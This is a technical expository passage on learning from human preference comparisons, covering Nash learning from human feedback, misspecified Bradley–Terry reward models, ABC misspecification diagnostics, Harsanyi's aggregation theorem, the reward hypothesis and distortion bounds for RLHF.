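Developers can avoid the triangle condition by training a general preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model that already answers questions like "which of these do you prefer?" and training it further on human labels. With enough data, such a model would correctly predict 70% for all three pairs in Population One. It also would not depend on which pairs developers sampled, as a Bradley–Terry reward does.

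The table still omits everything that the labels omitted, so even a perfect preference model could not distinguish Population One from Population Two.

Without scores, developers also need another way to decide what the language model should produce. Munos and colleagues treat the problem as a game. Two players each choose a policy, and each policy produces an answer to the same prompt. A player's payoff is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers that player's answer. Writing P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that policy π beats policy π′, the aim is to find

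π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing policy alone. The two payoffs add up to one and the players have the same options, so π* wins at least half the time against every other policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the idea to earlier theoretical work by Wang and others.

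In the cycle, a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C two times in three. The equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Every answer has a win rate of (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3, or one half, against this mixture, so no other policy can beat it more than half the time.

Munos and colleagues also show how the solution responds to small changes in the population. In their example, one type of person prefers A to B, a second prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, and each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If their shares are 31%, 34.5% and 34.5%, the equilibrium policy produces A and B 34.5% of the time each and C 31% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward ranks B slightly ahead, so maximising it without a penalty would produce only B. If the first type became slightly more common than the others, the reward-maximising policy would switch entirely to A,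 while the equilibrium would change only slightly.

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without a penalty and ignoring ties, Nash learning produces a mixture exactly when no answer beats all the others by majority vote. In Population One, P beats both H and G, so the equilibrium is to give P every time, even though 30% of people value it at nothing. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the method amounts to an existing voting rule called maximal lotteries, and prove that it has a better worst-case guarantee for average utility than RLHF.

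### Training towards the equilibrium

In practice, developers add the same KL penalty as in RLHF to keep both players close to the starting model. The game then has a single equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as the quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics. With penalty strength β and starting model π₀, the equilibrium policy satisfies

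π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β)

This has the same form as the best policy in RLHF, with each answer's reward replaced by its win rate against the trained model. One number per answer is therefore enough to specify the final policy. But those numbers depend on the policy, and finding them requires win rates for pairs of answers.

Munos and colleagues find the equilibrium with the Nash-MD algorithm. At each step, the current model produces one answer, and a blend of the current model and the starting model produces a rival. The preference model estimates the probability that the first answer wins, and training uses that probability as the reward. In the simplest setting, where the algorithm can adjust the probability of each answer directly, Munos and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most proportional to 1/T after T steps. Many older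 methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and using that average would require storing many copies of a large model.

Training a model only against itself is simpler, but the model can circle the equilibrium without settling. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible limit on this method's stability, proposes a stabilised version and applies it to language models.

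Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The version whose rival gave 12.5% weight to the starting model beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. The version with 75% weight won only 28.4% of the time. They caution that the comparison isn't fair, because the two methods rely on different learned models and they tuned neither thoroughly. A win rate from a single automated judge also can't show whether the method serves people who disagree with one another, which was one reason for proposing it.

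## When the assumed model of choice is wrong

Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward produces scores even when no scores can reproduce the preferences in the data. Population One and the preference cycle are both cases of misspecification, in which no setting of the model's parameters matches the real data distribution. Statisticians have studied what estimates a misspecified model gives and how an analyst might detect the problem.

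### The closest wrong answer

With enough data, maximum likelihood settles on the parameter whose predictions are closest to the data in KL divergence. Statisticians call this the pseudo-true value. In the notation of Frazier, Robert and Rousseau (2017), in *Model Misspecification in ABC*, it is

θ* = the value of θ that minimises KL(P₀ ‖ P_θ)

where P₀ is the real distribution and P_θ is the model's. Under reasonable conditions, ordinary Bayesian posteriors concentrate on the same value.

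Reward fitting gives more weight to pairs of answers that people compare more often. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proves that the weights don't matter if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and every pair has some chance of appearing. One set of reward differences then fits every pair exactly. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, a better fit to one pair means a worse fit to another, and the weights determine which pairs are fitted better.

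In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two times in three, the best rewards are equal if people compare every pair equally often. If they never compare one of the pairs, the result depends on which pair is missing:

| Missing pair | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) | Prediction for the missing pair | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | A wins 80% | A wins 33% |
| A and B | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | B wins 80% | B wins 33% |
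| B and C | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | C wins 80% | C wins 33% |

Each row fits the remaining two pairs perfectly, and each has a different winner. Even when no pair is missing, if people compare A with C half as often as the other pairs, A's reward is 0.17 above B's and B's is 0.17 above C's. A language model trained with a weak enough penalty would then give A almost every time.

Population One has no cycle, but its rewards also depend on which pairs are sampled. If nobody compares P with H, the two get equal rewards, because each beats G 70% of the time. Developers often draw the pairs from the starting model, so switching to a different starting model could change the ranking even if everyone's preferences stayed the same.

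Closeness can also be measured by discrepancies other than KL divergence. In *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025) define the target as the parameter that minimises a chosen discrepancy between the model and the real distribution, and show how to make valid inferences about that target when the model is wrong. The guarantee applies only to this closest parameter. For the cycle with equal sampling, it would support the conclusion that the best-fitting rewards are equal, but not that people are indifferent.

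### Misspecification in ABC

Because ABC matches simulated summaries to observed ones, a wrong model causes trouble only if it can't produce the observed summaries. Suppose that, as data accumulate, the observed summary settles at b₀ and the simulated one at b(θ). Frazier and colleagues call the model misspecified for ABC if

ε* = the smallest distance between b₀ and b(θ), over all θ

is greater than zero. This is more likely when there are more summaries than parameters.

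In their example, an analyst assumes that the data are normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, but the true variance is σ². The summaries are the sample mean and sample variance. Some value of θ can always match the observed mean, but as the dataset grows, the simulated variances settle at 1 and the observed variance settles at σ², so ε* is |σ² − 1|. With a large dataset and a tolerance below ε*, ABC rejects nearly every simulation, however many the analyst runs.

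Frazier and colleagues tried this with 100 observations, a true mean of 1 and true variances from 0.5 to 5. They ran 25,000 simulations and kept the closest 1%. Ordinary rejection sampling gave a fairly stable estimate of the mean, though it drifted from the truth as the variance error grew. A popular refinement uses regression to correct each kept value of θ for the remaining gap between the summaries. Its estimates became unstable even when the assumed variance was only slightly wrong, because the regression has to extrapolate to a summary that the model can't produce.

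They prove that the two methods can settle on completely different values as data accumulate, and that the intervals from rejection sampling can cover the target at almost any rate. They derive two diagnostics from these problems. An analyst can check how the acceptance rate falls as the tolerance shrinks, or run both methods and see whether the results agree. In this example, using the sample mean alone would have avoided most of these problems, but they warn that in real applications analysts may be unable to know which summaries are safe.

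### Good for estimation, useless for comparing models

A summary can be ideal for estimating a model's parameters and still provide almost no evidence about whether the model is right. Robert, Cornuet and colleagues (2011), in *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice*, show this using the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the data. If a summary S is sufficient within each model, and g(y) is the factor of the model's likelihood that doesn't involve the parameters, then

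Bayes factor from the data = g₁(y)/g₂(y) × Bayes factor from S

The factor g(y) cancels within one model but usually not between models, and the ratio g₁/g₂ can become arbitrarily large or small as the dataset grows.

For example, suppose a set of counts comes from either a Poisson or a geometric distribution. The sum of the counts is sufficient for the parameter of either one. But if the counts average 1, Robert and colleagues' formula gives a Bayes factor from the sum that approaches 4/e, or about 1.5 in favour of the Poisson, as observations are added, whichever distribution produced them. More data therefore never settles the question if only the sum is used. The variance of the counts would distinguish the two, since it is 1 for a Poisson distribution with mean 1 and 2 for a geometric distribution with the same mean.

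Robert and colleagues also simulated 100 genetic datasets in each of two experiments and asked which of two population histories had produced them. In the first experiment, ABC with 24 summaries almost always agreed with a much more direct calculation of the likelihood. With 15 summaries, it reached the opposite conclusion on 12% of the datasets. In the second, more complex experiment, the figure was 26%. With far more genetic data per population, ABC chose the correct history every time, so a poor summary doesn't always lead to the wrong choice.

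A follow-up, *Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice* (2011), concludes that analysts can't trust ABC model choice without further checks. *Likelihood-free Model Choice* (2015) points out that the ideal summary for model choice would be the models' posterior probabilities. These aren't available when ABC is necessary, so the paper's method estimates them and then uses the estimates as summaries.

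### Summaries that hide the problem

Some researchers choose summaries of the data to avoid features that the model can't reproduce. *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Huang, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of fitting a normal distribution to skewed data. A normal distribution can match the data's mean and variance but not its skewness. The paper therefore treats misspecification as a property of the model and the summary together.

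Their method trains a neural network to summarise the data, and adds a penalty when the observed summary lies far from the simulated ones. A weight λ controls the penalty, and setting it to zero gives standard training. If λ is very large, the network gives every dataset the same summary. The observed summary then matches the simulated ones perfectly but contains no information, so the posterior equals the prior.

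Huang and colleagues tested their method on a model of animal populations, after replacing 10% or 20% of the observed series with series on a scale ten times too large. The standard neural method gave estimates outside the range the prior allowed, while theirs stayed near the true values. However, they chose λ using data simulated at the true parameters, which a real analyst wouldn't have. On radio measurements that their simulator was known not to fit, their method reduced the mismatch between predictions and data from 0.11 to 0.03, although the predictions still lacked several peaks in the data.

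Cosmologists, who have only one universe to observe, face the same trade-off. More detailed summaries constrain the parameters more tightly, but they also require the simulator to be accurate in more respects. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example. An observation can lie well outside the cloud of simulated points but look ordinary on each axis separately, so an analyst who keeps only one coordinate will miss the mismatch.

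Pierre and colleagues' own summary had 3,677 coefficients. In an earlier analysis using it, estimates were biased on test catalogues from other simulators, and neural networks that performed equally well in validation disagreed about the real galaxies. The team discarded the components that differed between simulators and transformed the rest to bring the real observation within the simulated range. The resulting estimates of two cosmological parameters were still 1.4 and 3.1 times as precise as those from a standard analysis. Analyses with other summaries had not found such problems, but the team suggests that those analyses may have used weaker tests.

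### Checking a reward model

The parallel with reward models is again an analogy rather than a published result, supported by calculations for the invented populations.

A flexible Bradley–Terry reward reproduces every win total, so if the totals are the summary, ε* is zero for Population One, for the cycle, and for any other population in which every pair of answers divides opinion. Like the sum of the counts in the Poisson example, the win totals are enough to fit the model, but no check that uses only them can detect that the model is wrong.

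Win totals are also robust in Huang and colleagues' sense, because they leave out what the model can't reproduce. That is useful when the misfit comes from a faulty instrument, but in Population One the misfit comes from 30% of the people.

Accuracy on new labels, a common way to grade reward models, doesn't help either. The ranking P, H, G predicts 70% of labels correctly on every pair in Population One, and no prediction that ignores who is choosing can do better. Detecting the problem requires information that the totals leave out:

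| Check | Extra information | If one shared Bradley–Terry reward were right | Population One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle sum of log-odds | Win rate for each pair | 0 | 0.85 |
| Prediction for P over G, fitted without that pair | Labels held back from fitting | 84% | 70% |
| Choices of P over H, by group | Who gave each label | 64% in both groups | 100% and 0% |
| People who reverse their choice between P and H | The same question asked twice | 46% | 0% |

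The last two checks can detect the problem with far fewer labels than a test of the pooled win rates. If everyone shared the fitted reward and wavered independently, the chance that none of ten people reversed their choice would be about 0.2%.

The first two can also miss persistent disagreement, because a population whose fixed rankings follow a Luce model has pooled win rates that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Asking people the same question twice would still reveal the disagreement, since each person would give the same answer both times. Comparing groups works only if the developer chooses the right groups. If Population One's minority made up 30% of every country, a breakdown by country would show no difference.

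Developers can also refit the reward after changing the weight on some pairs. If the model is right, the rewards should change only by sampling error, but in the cycle, the option with the highest reward changes. Disagreement between reward networks that predict equally well could be another warning, as it was for the galaxies. But networks that share a wrong assumption may agree, so agreement isn't strong evidence that the assumption is right.

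### Other assumptions about how people choose

Dumoulin and colleagues interpret reward fitting as estimating a probability distribution. Suppose an annotator has an implicit distribution p* over answers and chooses A over B with probability p*(A)/(p*(A) + p*(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with r = log p*, so the fitted reward recovers p* up to a constant. If the annotator uses p* to choose in some other way, the same procedure does not recover p*.

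For example, a language model gives any particular long sentence a low probability because it multiplies the probabilities of many words. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model only on long sentences and used it as a simulated annotator. Under the ordinary choice rule, it chose short sentences over long ones 97% of the time. When they adjusted the rule for length, the figure fell to 5%. The implicit distribution was the same in both cases, but the assumed link between it and the choices had changed.

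Dumoulin and colleagues then simulated two annotators judging coffee at different temperatures, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. After training on 32,768 choices that didn't identify the annotator, the model favoured lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes, because each prefers it to the other's favourite. When a single simulated annotator liked both iced and hot coffee, the same procedure recovered both preferences. Similarly, language models trained on choices from one annotator who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones produced many medium-length sentences. The researchers could separate the two coffee annotators without knowing who made which choice, but the same approach failed on sentences.

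Most methods also assume that people compare clips of an agent's actions by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead go by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, and another a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, because the crash comes after the clip ends, but the second has the lower regret.

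The two assumptions also differ in what can be learned from labels. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either w or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if w is above 10. Someone who always chooses the higher partial return prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whether w is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from their choices which action is better. We can tell if they choose by regret, because they then prefer the action that is better on average even when it turns out badly. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret are always enough to identify the best policies, while choices based on partial return sometimes aren't.

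"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" compared two assumptions about how people choose between clips of behavior. Under partial return, they favor the clip with the higher total reward, and under regret, the one closer to optimal behavior. The data were 1,812 choices from 50 people who watched clips of a delivery van in a simple game. Partial return predicted these choices with an average loss of 0.62 nats and regret with 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. With small training sets, rewards fitted under the regret assumption led to near-optimal driving more often, while with large ones both assumptions worked. The distinction matters less for ordinary RLHF, which usually treats a whole answer as one action. It could matter more for models that people judge on long sequences of actions.

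### Training people to match the model

Developers can also try to change how people choose, rather than improve the model of choice. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a similar delivery game. They taught every participant the game's true rewards, then tried to get them to choose according to either partial return or regret. Some participants saw the relevant number beside each clip, and others learned to calculate it themselves. For a third group, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

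| Change | Target | People (changed/control) | Choices closer to the target? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
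| New question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 9/9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

The effect of the new question was small even where it was statistically significant. In another experiment, where the van could enter tunnels with random exits, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes instead moved choices significantly towards the regret model. Most of these groups were small, and the tests appear to treat each choice, rather than each person, as a separate observation, which would overstate the evidence from nine or ten people. Showing participants the number is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the true reward.

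Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say these methods change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They had set the true reward in the game, so they could check whether the learned reward led to good driving. In RLHF nobody knows the true reward, so a better fit could mean that labellers are expressing their values more clearly or that they are answering a different question. The paper describes human judgements in RLHF as closer to survey measurements than to observations of stable preferences.

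Suppose a developer asks everyone in Population One which answer most people would prefer, and everyone knows what the majority thinks. All the labels would then favour P over H and H over G. The groups would agree, nobody would reverse their choice, and the misfit would disappear from the data. The data would also give no sign that 30% of people value P at nothing.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking different questions to collect separate datasets, each with its own assumption about how people choose. The answers can be useful together. For example, people would judge winning a lottery to be a better outcome than losing it, but would call buying the ticket a mistake if asked about the decision.

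## When one number is enough, and what the wrong number costs

The Bradley–Terry reward is only one of the scalars a developer could use, and others may not share its faults. For one common goal, a developer would need only one number per answer, even if they knew everyone's utilities.

### Why mean utility can be enough

Suppose one policy has to serve everyone, and the goal is the highest average utility. If the policy gives answer y with probability π(y), that average is

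Σ π(y) × (mean utility of y), summed over all answers y

This goal depends on people's utilities only through the mean utility of each response. The KL penalty depends only on the two policies, so the best policy is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(mean utility of y / β), regardless of how much people disagree or which group they belong to. The means are therefore decision-sufficient for this goal. For Population One, the means 0.70, 0.90 and 0.86 give the same policy as the full table.

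Shirali and colleagues argue that the mean is also the natural target for a shared policy. They prove, under weak conditions, that a formula for combining people's utilities gives a consistent ranking of answers only if it is a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant. This is because choices reveal only the differences between one person's utilities. Subtracting 1 from all of the minority's utilities in Population One changes nobody's choices. Every mean falls by 0.3, so the ranking by mean utility stays the same. But a developer who wanted the best result for the worse-off group would switch from H to G, because H is now worth −0.1 to the minority and G is worth 0.

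Protecting the worst-off can still be a good goal, but it requires a developer to know how well off people are, which comparisons don't reveal. The theorem also allows unequal weights, but Shirali and colleagues think those would need a strong justification.

The means are hard to obtain, since anonymous two-way choices can't determine them.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published an argument for adding up utilities that doesn't assume the average is what matters. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It has three conditions:

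1. The ranking of lotteries from best to worst overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the same axioms.
3. If lottery A is at least as good as B for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that, on suitably chosen scales, the overall ranking matches the sum of everyone's expected utilities. Roughly, the first two conditions make overall value and each person's expected utility linear in the probabilities. The third makes overall value depend only on people's expected utilities. Since all these quantities are linear, overall value must be a weighted sum of the expected utilities.

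The difficulty lies in choosing the scales. A person's ranking of lotteries fixes neither the zero nor the unit of that person's utility, so the theorem can't tell us whether one person's 1.0 is worth as much as another's. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi therefore established only a weighted sum. In Population One, the weights decide which answer is best:

| Weight of a minority member's utility (majority member = 1) | Best answer |
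|---|---|
| Below 0.26 | P |
| 0.26 to 2.33 | H |
| Above 2.33 | G |

The Bradley–Terry ranking, P, H, G, is the one we would get if we counted each minority member's utility at about a quarter of its value or less.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank lotteries and may not measure well-being. If utility were the square root of well-being, for instance, adding utilities would give extra weight to gains by the badly off. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was making the word precise rather than confusing two quantities. Reward models raise a similar question because their utilities come from how consistently people choose, not from how they rank lotteries, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't directly justify adding them. Adding them would also give more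 weight to someone who is decisive by temperament than to someone who cares just as much but hesitates.

Others reject the conditions. Suppose a doctor has one dose of medicine and two patients who would benefit equally. The sum of expected utilities is the same whether the doctor picks a patient or tosses a coin, but many people consider the coin toss fairer. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what goals to give a powerful AI, argues that we should give up intuitions in favour of equality when they conflict with the axioms, because the axioms are so basic. That seems too quick, since the coin toss example is a reason to doubt that overall value must obey the axioms.

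### The reward hypothesis

A separate question is whether a scalar can express a single agent's goal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward, an idea now known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when it holds. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Given their definitions, the hypothesis is true exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms:

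- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
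- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms are the standard ones from expected utility theory, and they guarantee a utility for each complete history. The fifth makes it possible to divide that utility into rewards that each depend only on the latest observation and action.

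Some reasonable goals violate these axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar can't express goals with incomparable values, which violate completeness. A hard limit can violate independence. Suppose an assistant should be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harm at 1 or below. Answer X has helpfulness 10 and harm 2, and answer Y has helpfulness 5 and harm 0, so only Y is allowed. Now suppose the assistant refuses half the time, whichever answer it would otherwise give, and a refusal has helpfulness 0 and harm 0. X's expected harm falls to 1, so X is allowed, and it is now preferred to Y because its expected helpfulness is 5, compared with 2.5 for Y.

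Risk aversion can violate the fifth axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to collect 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it should collect the other number, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't produce this behaviour unless the agent's observations include the first result. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such rewards can't express some tasks. It also gives efficient algorithms that construct such a reward for a task or determine that none exists. The fifth axiom matters less in ordinary RLHF, which scores each answer as a whole.

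Psychologists have found that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This distinction defends the hypothesis but doesn't help RLHF much, because developers infer the goal from behaviour. Pooling choices can also create preference cycles, which violate transitivity.

### "Reward is enough" and its critics

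*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the bolder claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. For example, to avoid hunger, a squirrel needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it buried, and social skills to stop others from stealing them. This claim is about the abilities an agent develops, whereas the reward hypothesis is about the goals a reward can express. But the paper also states that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

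Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for helpfulness and safety. Whatever the weights, the third has a weighted average of 4 and one of the first two has at least 5, so the third never wins, even for a user who cares most about the lower of the two scores. They add that no scalar can represent a strict priority, under which no gain in helpfulness makes up for any loss of safety.

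The first objection applies to weighted sums but not to every scalar. If the reward were the lower of the two scores, (4, 4) would win. In a follow-up post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that developers can use nonlinear formulas like this, but point out some drawbacks. The agent may receive no reward until a task ends, which slows learning, and may have to keep track of the separate scores anyway. These drawbacks are small in RLHF, where the reward usually arrives only at the end of an answer.

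It also matters whether scores are averaged before or after taking the lower one. If a policy tosses a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the lower score is always 0, but the average scores are 5 and 5. Rewarding an agent with the lower score on each task therefore favors (4, 4) over the coin toss, while a user who cares about the lower of the two long-run averages prefers the coin toss.

A stronger argument for keeping objectives separate is that priorities change. An agent that has learned how its actions affect each objective can adjust quickly, while one that has seen only the combined reward has to learn again. Mean utilities have the same weakness as a combined reward. If Population One's minority grew to 60%, G would become the best answer, with a mean of 0.92, but a developer who had kept only the three original means couldn't calculate this.

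Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for each round pebble it collects and goes on to invent tools, persuade people to help and build a company. Vamplew and colleagues think this agent resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Separate safety objectives might help, but designers would still have to think of the relevant harms, and once they had, they could also subtract penalties for those harms from a scalar reward.

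Some readers thought Vamplew and colleagues had attacked a straw man, since the reward-is-enough hypothesis doesn't itself specify a scalar. Vamplew and colleagues reply that Silver and colleagues' paper defines reward as a scalar, and recall Sutton saying in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Silver and colleagues prefer scalar methods because a solution to the general problem also solves its special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that vectors are more general, since a scalar is a vector with one entry.

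But their preferred method also ends in a scalar, because the agent combines several rewards with a utility function to decide what to do. So the disagreement is largely about when to compress. Compressing before training uses fewer resources and works if the goal is settled, but keeping the objectives separate makes it easier to change the goal later.

### Goals that need more than the mean

The mean is no longer enough when the goal is something other than average utility under one shared policy. Population Two, in which people make the same choices as in Population One but for different reasons, makes this clearer. Its majority values P, H and G at 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and its minority values them at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If the model gives a single fixed answer for the first three goals, the best choices are:

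| Goal | Population One | Population Two | Information needed besides the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | H | P | None |
| Best result for the worse-off group | H | H | Each group's utilities, on comparable scales |
| Highest average, excluding answers that over 10% of people value at 0 | H | H | How utilities are distributed |
| Matching people's first choices | P 70%, G 30% | P 70%, G 30% | The share of people who prefer each answer |
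| Personalising | P for the majority, G for the minority | P for the majority, G for the minority | Which group each user belongs to |

Personalising raises average utility from 0.90 to 1.0 in Population One, and from 0.70 to 0.76 in Population Two. A reward averaged over everyone can't achieve this, because it gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that chatbots with user accounts often have relevant information, such as custom instructions and memories of earlier conversations.

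### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues use a measure called distortion to describe how much is lost when a method learns from comparisons. Distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss.

They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses A over B with probability σ(k(u(A) − u(B))), where k measures how sharply choices follow utility. If someone values A 0.1 more than B, they choose A 52% of the time when k is 1 and 73% when k is 10. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

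(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible answers, even with unlimited people. For large k, this is about k/2.

The loss occurs because σ is steep near zero and flattens as the gap in utility grows. When k is 10, a gap of 0.01 raises the chance of choosing the better answer by about 2.5 percentage points above an even split. A gap of 1 is a hundred times larger but raises it by only 50 points, so the weaker preference has about five times as much influence per unit of utility.

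The proof balances a few strong preferences against many weak ones. With k at 10, suppose 4.8% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. A's mean utility is about 0.048, about five times the others' 0.0095, yet every pair has a win rate of 50%. A method can't identify A from the labels, so it can only guess.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes this effect as a weighting of people. When the features that distinguish answers follow a normal distribution, RLHF recovers a weighted average of people's utilities, and each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. Someone who splits their choices 50/50 has a variance of 0.25, and someone who chooses the same way 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, so the undecided person gets about 25 times as much weight.

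If people in Population One wavered according to this model, the result would depend on k:

| k | P over H | H over G | P over G | Reward ranking | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 51% | 47% | H, G, P | 1.08 |
| 5 | 44% | 55% | 51% | H, P, G | 2.53 |
| 10 | 51% | 59% | 62% | P, H, G | 5.00 |
| No wavering | 70% | 70% | 70% | P, H, G | No limit |

When k is 1, σ is nearly straight over the range of utility gaps, so the reward ranks answers by mean utility. As people become more decisive, the reward depends more on how many people prefer an answer and less on how strongly they prefer it.

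More comparisons per person could help, because a method could then use the connections between one person's choices. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the same bound still applies to RLHF, Nash learning and any other method that rarely picks an answer that would lose a majority vote against each of the others. Many datasets also contain little information about each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset used to rank language models, in which about 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

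### Why RLHF can do worse

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time, achieves the best possible guarantee. The policy it finds wins at least half the time against the permitted policy with the highest average utility, so the curve of σ limits the gap in average utility between the two. The guarantee holds for any starting model, any limit on KL divergence and any mix of comparisons.

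RLHF compares answers by their average performance against others, so the curve can affect the result twice. Without a limit on KL divergence, RLHF's distortion for large k is between about k and k²/4. When the policy has to stay close to a starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. It has no upper limit for any given k if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

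An example with k at 10, based on the proof by Gölz and colleagues, shows how this can happen:

| | Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean utility | | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

Suppose that C is 100,000 times as common in the comparison data as A or B. The rewards for A and B then depend almost entirely on how each does against C. B beats C 0.0245% of the time, thanks to its few enthusiasts, and A beats C 0.0223% of the time, so B gets the higher reward. Suppose also that the starting model splits its answers evenly between A and B and practically never gives C. A KL limit of 0.69 allows the policy to shift entirely from A to B, but not to make C common. RLHF therefore gives B almost every time, and average utility is about 500 times lower than if it gave A.

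Few real datasets are likely to be this badly matched to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparison data come from the starting model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues later showed that RLHF can be nearly optimal in that case. Distortion is also a worst-case measure, so a method with a better guarantee won't always give a better answer. In Population One, for example, where nobody wavers, Nash learning also gives P every time. The Nash guarantee covers the average over the whole population, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* points out that it doesn't extend to subgroups.

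### How training magnifies a majority

The cost of a wrong ranking also depends on how strongly training favours the top answer. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two answers when a share p of people prefer y. They prove that the best policy under RLHF or DPO satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × p^(1/β)

They report that developers typically set the penalty β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises each share to a power between 10 and 100. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, a 70/30 split becomes odds of (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. With β at 0.01, even a 51/49 split becomes odds of about 55 to 1. The starting model can partly offset this. If it gave the minority's answer 100 times as often as the majority's, the odds of 4,800 to 1 would fall to 48 to 1.

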